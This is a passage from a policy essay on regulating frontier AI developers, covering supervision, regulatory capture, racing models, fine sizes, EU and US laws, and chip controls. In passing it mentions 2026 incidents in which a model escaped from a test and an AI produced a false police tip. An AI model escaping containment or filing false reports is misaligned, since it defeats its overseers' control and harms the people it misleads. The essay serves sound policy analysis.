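Under enforced self-regulation, the firm's rules need public approval, which gives the regulator a fixed standard. If the coal company in the 1992 book had been free to change its approved roof plan without further approval, it could have made an unsupported roof legal in advance.

However, there are good reasons to let developers revise their frameworks. Developers learn which tests are useless and which safeguards fail, and Anthropic promised regular updates in its original policy for that reason. The policy had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, less than five months after version 3.0. An agency that had to approve every edit would either slow useful corrections or approve edits with little scrutiny. Developers might also promise less if they could not withdraw a promise later.

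As a compromise, a regulator could let a developer strengthen its framework immediately but require approval, or at least advance notice and a chance to object, before the developer weakens a safeguard. This would keep most of the flexibility and restore the standard that tit-for-tat enforcement needs. But some revisions strengthen one safeguard and weaken another. Anthropic's February revision, for example, removed a commitment to pause while adding external review. The regulator would have to know enough to judge the overall effect of such changes.

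### Supervision

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills of GovAI proposes building that knowledge through supervision, which he describes as a combination of two powers that bank regulators already have. Officials can obtain a firm's internal information without opening a formal investigation, and they have discretion to act on what they find. Congress or another legislature would prohibit developers from training models above a certain size unless they submitted to supervision. Officials could then read internal documents, interview staff at any level, observe meetings and find out how a developer uses its unreleased models. They could start with informal advice and, if risks became serious, delay a release, require changes or revoke a licence.

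This fits the theory well, since supervisors would begin with persuasion and treat companies more lightly if they are open with them. It also reduces the problem of shifting standards, because supervisors with discretion can act without waiting for a company to breach its own document. But Wills accepts that discretion has drawbacks, including arbitrary decisions, uncertainty for companies and a new target for hackers. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the longer paper, recommends supervision only where no other approach can achieve the aim. The incidents of 2026 suggest that frontier AI meets this condition, but they are not conclusive because governments have not yet tried the wider reporting duties and investigative powers that LawAI recommends.

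A more intensive version would assign each developer a permanent team that continuously receives information from the company. The US Federal Reserve does something similar for the largest banks. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach et al., 2015) describes teams of 15 to 20 staff for each of the eight biggest in 2014. Continuous attention makes sense for AI because the danger may come from a model in internal use, months before any release would prompt an inspection. With so few leading developers, the cost would be manageable. But the team would still depend on the company to sort its records, and it could not read hundreds of millions of transcripts unaided. Employees could also keep their most sensitive conversations off the record.

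### The price of a close relationship

Closer supervision increases the risk of regulatory capture. Ayres and Braithwaite explain that repeated contact lets officials and firms learn, slowly and at little risk, whether they can trust each other to keep a corrupt bargain. They compare this with policing, where corruption is more likely in squads that regularly deal with the same illegal gambling businesses than among officers who investigate burglaries.

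Capture does not require a bribe. In Ayres and Braithwaite's model, lobbying leads an agency to put a weight *α* on the firm's interests and 1 − *α* on the public's. Each side's outcomes in Scholz's game can be scored from 1 for the worst to 4 for the best. If the firm evades and the agency stays lenient, the firm scores 4 and the public 1. If the agency punishes the evasion, both score 2. The agency therefore values leniency at

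(1 − *α*) × 1 + *α* × 4 = 1 + 3*α*,

which exceeds 2 once *α* is more than one third. On these figures, a regulator can care almost twice as much about the public as about the firm and still let evasion pass.

AI regulators would be especially exposed to capture because they would deal with a handful of companies that pay far better than governments do, and would often learn the technology from the people they oversee. Wills's longer paper lists precautions from other industries, such as moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years and making them wait before taking a job with a firm they supervised. But Ayres and Braithwaite warn that rotating staff also disrupts the relationships on which cooperation depends. Limiting officials' discretion has a similar drawback, because it prevents them from agreeing to better solutions than the rulebook offers.

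### Bringing in outsiders

Tripartism would keep the close relationship between regulator and firms but include a public interest group with full access to the regulator's information. The group need not be a charity or free of self-interest. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that an association of car rental firms could defend drivers' interest in reliable cars. For AI, the equivalent might be companies that would suffer from an attack like the one on Hugging Face, or an association of security researchers like those who exposed the RubyGems incident.

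Giving the group full access to a regulator's files would be dangerous because they might reveal how to steal or misuse a model. A workable version would probably have to admit only vetted experts and withhold some technical details, which would weaken the safeguard. The group would also need money for specialists, since Ayres and Braithwaite say that tripartism fails when the weaker party has no power or information of its own. Baldwin and Black report other objections, including disputes over whom such groups represent and the risk of gridlock. Present law provides nothing close to this arrangement. Under SB 53, the public receives only an annual aggregate of incident reports, and the state cannot share individual reports with other developers exposed to the same failure.

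Outside evaluators are easier to introduce because they can work under confidentiality agreements. They can repeat a developer's tests and examine an incident in detail, and Arnold and Llerena think they are well placed to investigate cases like July's. Their independence matters as much as their skill, because an evaluator whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to please it. If only the developer's framework requires a review, the developer can remove that requirement in the next version. A regulator could avoid both problems by appointing the evaluators itself and charging the developer for their work.

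Whistleblowers can reveal problems that neither officials nor evaluators thought to ask about. SB 53 protects employees who work on the most serious risks from retaliation and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. This is weaker than the 1992 scheme, which would have made it a crime for a head of compliance to keep quiet after being overruled by management. Protected employees may still stay silent, especially if they own valuable shares in the company. They also can't report a problem before someone notices it, and nobody inside Anthropic could have reported the false police tip until somebody there had noticed it.

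## Does competition leave the regulator's strongest threat credible?

Responsive regulation relies on firms believing that the regulator will use its harshest sanction if necessary. Competition makes this harder to believe. A developer in a close race gains more by breaking the rules, so a larger penalty is needed to deter it, and a government that fears losing to another country has a reason not to impose that penalty.

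### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

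Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Cutting safety a little improves a team's chance of winning, but makes disaster likelier if it wins. For *n* teams, the two effects balance at

*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. If *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent, and halving the enmity between those five brings it down to 60 per cent. A higher *μ* also lowers the risk, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

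Knowing more about capability can make the race more dangerous. In the model, the chance of disaster for two fully hostile teams with *μ* = 2 is zero if neither team knows either's capability, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both. A leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. This is a reason to send some capability results to the regulator in confidence instead of publishing them. It doesn't justify keeping safety practices secret, because the model varies only what teams know about capability.

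The model has no regulator, and nobody has measured its parameters. It also treats the race as a single contest, whereas real developers sell products along the way and can lose customers through a public failure. But it shows what a common rule could achieve. In the example with a 50 per cent risk, both teams cut safety equally, so neither gains an advantage. If a regulator enforced a minimum safety level of 0.9, each team would still win half the time, and the risk would fall to 10 per cent.

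### How large does the penalty have to be?

In Scholz's example, evading once saves the firm $1m, but complying again while the agency punishes it costs an extra $2m. So the expected punishment is $2m multiplied by *w*, the chance of another round. Now suppose that each evasion also brings a competitive gain of $1.5m, perhaps from a contract that goes to whoever releases first. Punishment deters the firm only if

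2*w* > 1 + 1.5, or *w* > 1.25.

No probability can exceed 1, so one round of ordinary punishment never deters this firm. An extra sanction of $4m in the next round could deter it. If the firm is certain that the agency will use the sanction, the condition becomes 6*w* > 2.5, which holds if *w* is above about 0.42. But if the firm thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that the agency will use it, the condition is 2.4*w* > 2.5, and deterrence fails again. With *w* at 0.8, the firm would have to put that chance above about 28 per cent to be deterred. These figures extend Scholz's example and are not estimates for AI. They also assume that the agency detects every evasion.

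Competition can also help the regulator, because many firms cut corners only when they expect rivals to do so. Chester Bowles's wartime estimate was that 75 per cent of firms will probably comply if there is a credible threat to punish the 5 per cent who evade the rules. If frontier developers behave similarly, most would welcome a minimum standard that stops rivals from undercutting them. Anthropic's stated reasons for dropping its promise to pause sound like those of a firm in the 75 per cent.

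The percentages don't transfer well, since 5 per cent of a dozen developers is less than one company. Bowles was also describing price controls, where one dishonest shop makes little difference to the rest. In an AI race, a single evader near the front could push every other developer to cut back on safety, so a regulator has to be able to stop the strongest company as well as the typical one.

### Sanctions on paper

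A harsher penalty is useless if nobody expects the regulator to impose it. Closing a company is too drastic a response to most breaches. Ayres and Braithwaite warn that even a regulator with severe powers, which they call a "benign big gun", may lose in court or back down the first time it tries to use them.

Until then, an agency can bluff. Ayres and Braithwaite describe Keith Hawkins's 1984 study of British water-pollution inspectors, who could threaten only trivial fines. The inspectors emphasized the humiliation of appearing in court and made prosecution look inevitable. Ayres and Braithwaite doubt that such a bluff would last long in a more litigious country such as the United States, and frontier developers can afford very good lawyers.

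Three of the main laws on frontier AI give regulators quite different powers.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Maximum fine** | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | $1m per violation | $1m for a first violation, $3m for each later one |
| **Power to restrict or withdraw a model** | Yes, in the EU market | None | None on safety grounds |
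| **Start date** | Enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| **Use by early December 2026** | Information requests; no known fine or withdrawal | No known penalty | Not yet in force |

Both American laws let the state fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, but legislators reduced the maximum fines before the laws took effect. SB 53's maximum was originally $10m, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment cut New York's maximums from $10m and $30m to $1m and $3m.

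New York's disclosure requirement resembles a licence, but the section setting it out includes no power to refuse a statement because a model is dangerous. Under the final text, published by the New York State Senate, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. The specific penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

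### Fines against revenue

*AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, October 2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July. A company with half of that would take in $1 million in under 11 minutes. SB 53's fine could matter more if it brought bad publicity or if a court counted many separate violations, but the money alone would not change a decision about when to release a model.

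The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $1.5 billion, large enough for any board to notice. However, *Article 101*, the Act's provision on fines as published by the European Commission, bases the percentage on turnover in the preceding financial year. If a developer's revenue has tripled since then, a 3 per cent fine is 1 per cent of its current revenue. A company that expects to win a decisive lead might still pay the fine rather than comply.

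No fine can make a company bear the full cost of a catastrophe that does more damage than the company is worth. If a release has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, the expected cost to the public is $100 billion. A company worth $1.75 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value after its first day of public trading in November, can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is at most $17.5 billion. It therefore has too little reason to be careful, even if the courts work perfectly and there are survivors to sue.

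Regulators can partly avoid this problem by penalising conduct before any harm occurs. A fine for skipping a safety test only has to exceed what the developer expected to gain by skipping it, after allowing for the chance of escaping detection. It does not have to match the damage from a catastrophe. If competition makes the gain too large for a fine to deter the conduct, the regulator needs a sanction that stops it directly.

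### Missing steps and a risky first case

The EU has most of an enforcement pyramid. The Commission can request information, evaluate a model and open a "structured dialogue" with its developer. The European Commission's *Article 93* then lets it make the developer's commitments binding, or "request" that the developer reduce a risk or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. But the Act's penalty for ignoring a request is the same 3 per cent fine. Withdrawal also covers only the EU market, so a developer could keep training and using the model elsewhere.

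California and New York go almost directly from reporting duties to a small fine. They lack moderate sanctions such as temporarily limiting one dangerous capability, banning internal research use of a model until a review is complete, or removing an incompetent manager. Ayres and Braithwaite describe another option, which needs few officials. The US Securities and Exchange Commission persuaded Gulf Oil and the brokerage E. F. Hutton to pay for independent lawyers, who reported publicly on the companies' misconduct and which senior managers should go. After an incident, a regulator could press an AI developer to pay for a similar investigation, with the understanding that refusal would lead to a harsher sanction.

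The EU's powers are now getting their first test. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative. The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including the number of incidents and how the companies had changed their safety practices. Uuk also describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urge the EU to use its "full escalation ladder", up to fines and removal from the market.

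Fining a company over these incidents would be risky, because lawyers dispute whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. If the Commission lost, every developer would learn that the Commission's strongest power was weaker than it looked. A safer first case might concern a misleading answer to an information request, which is a separate ground for a fine under Article 101 and would be easier to prove. Ayres and Braithwaite think a single famous victory can give an agency a reputation that lasts for years.

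Slow enforcement and a small staff also weaken the threat. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that under draft rules, any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year time limit for imposing a fine, up to a maximum of ten years. This would stop a company from avoiding a fine by delaying, but a fine several years away hardly deters a developer that thinks the race will be over by then. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

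### Would a government stop its own champion?

Shutting down a leading AI company would be a political decision as much as a regulatory one. In early November 2026 President Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*). A December 2025 executive order had already directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they considered too burdensome (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). A developer could reasonably doubt that the federal government would close it down over a safety breach.

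Competition with China raises the same concern as the race between teams, except that the competitors are states. A floor that binds only American companies may slow them without slowing their foreign rivals. But the race model suggests that a leader has room for some caution. If both sides know each other's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between them. A government with a comfortable lead therefore has less reason to argue that it cannot accept safety rules. Measures that widen the lead can also increase enmity, though. If the lead doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 while enmity doubles from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety level stays at 0.4.

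Governments also depend on the companies they would have to punish. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, having told the US government first. According to Digg's summary, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research*, the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research. The companies said in their statement that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards, but they did not announce a pause. The agency was still at the persuasion stage of the enforcement pyramid, even on a matter of national security, and it relied on the companies for much of what it knew.

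Rivalry with China does not protect a leading developer from every government sanction. In early 2026, after Anthropic refused to allow the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and the Defense Department labelled it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the government's action in court. But the government was punishing a company for keeping restrictions on its technology, so the case is little evidence of whether it would punish one for having too few. Developers may even conclude from the dispute that displeasing the government is more dangerous than neglecting safety.

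### When developers ask for rules

Some developers want the government to have stronger powers. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

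David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*. The suspicion is reasonable, because a large company can afford evaluators more easily than a small one and may help to write the standards that its challengers have to meet. But a power to block training would apply first to whoever is training the most dangerous models, including Anthropic. How far the rules favoured existing companies would depend especially on whether small developers were exempt and who chose the tests.

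These appeals are also consistent with Bowles's estimate, since a developer may be willing to accept a restriction only if its rivals face the same one. They are weaker evidence of how a developer would behave if a regulator blocked its model but allowed a competitor's, because asking for a law is much easier than obeying it.

The politics may be changing, as Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, the publication Transformer judged strong AI legislation much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. European leaders hope the result will help them reach a global agreement, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises.

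### Cutting off computing power

Frontier models need huge numbers of specialised chips, so a government could incapacitate a developer by cutting off its computing power. This sanction has an advantage over revoking a licence, because the government can apply it by degrees. It could first freeze a developer's purchases of new chips, then limit the size of its next training run, and cut off most of its capacity only if the developer still refused to cooperate. Those steps would fill part of the gap between a fine and closure.

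The United States already uses chips as leverage against foreign rivals. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The Business Times, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese developer Moonshot would expect the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost overseas access entirely. That would seriously delay Moonshot without incapacitating it. Smuggling weakens the controls further, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate in December that computers with the company's chips were probably being smuggled.

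Using chip controls against a disobedient American developer would take a different law and much more political will. Hospitals, banks and government departments might rely on models running on the developer's chips, so a regulator would want to restrict training while leaving existing services online. It would also need to know what each data centre was doing. Even then, chip controls would not let it recall a model whose weights were already public, and they would work less well as developers learned to do more with less computing power.

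### Borrowing strength from others

Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economics*, suggests that countries with weak agencies can compensate by building networks. Under this "networked" escalation, the agency brings in more partners as a firm continues to resist. Campaigners can themselves shame a company, organise a boycott or take it to court.

For frontier AI, the partners might include other governments, insurers and large customers. Several countries could restrict a model together, which would make it harder for the developer to threaten to leave any one market. Insurers could refuse to cover a company until an outside evaluator had examined it, and banks or public bodies could require the same examination before buying from it. None of them would have to close the company, so their threats may be easier to believe. The AI Office has begun to build some of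 the necessary connections. Mätzler reports that it has opened channels for public complaints, whistleblowers and businesses that build on other companies' models.

Braithwaite also recommends letting whistleblowers prosecute their company and keep 25 per cent of the penalty. Under a $1m cap, a whistleblower would receive at most $250,000, which is unlikely to tempt an employee with valuable shares. A $1.5 billion fine would bring the whistleblower $375m. Current American law provides little scope for such prosecutions, and the RAISE Act expressly creates no private right to sue over violations.

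Networks have limits too. Neither an insurer nor a developer can pay for a catastrophe whose damages exceed its resources, and campaigners cannot object to an internal model they have never heard of. Customers may also prefer the most capable product to the safest one. Braithwaite still thinks responsive regulation needs a severe sanction at the top of the pyramid, and a developer racing for a decisive lead might ignore anyone who could not physically stop it.
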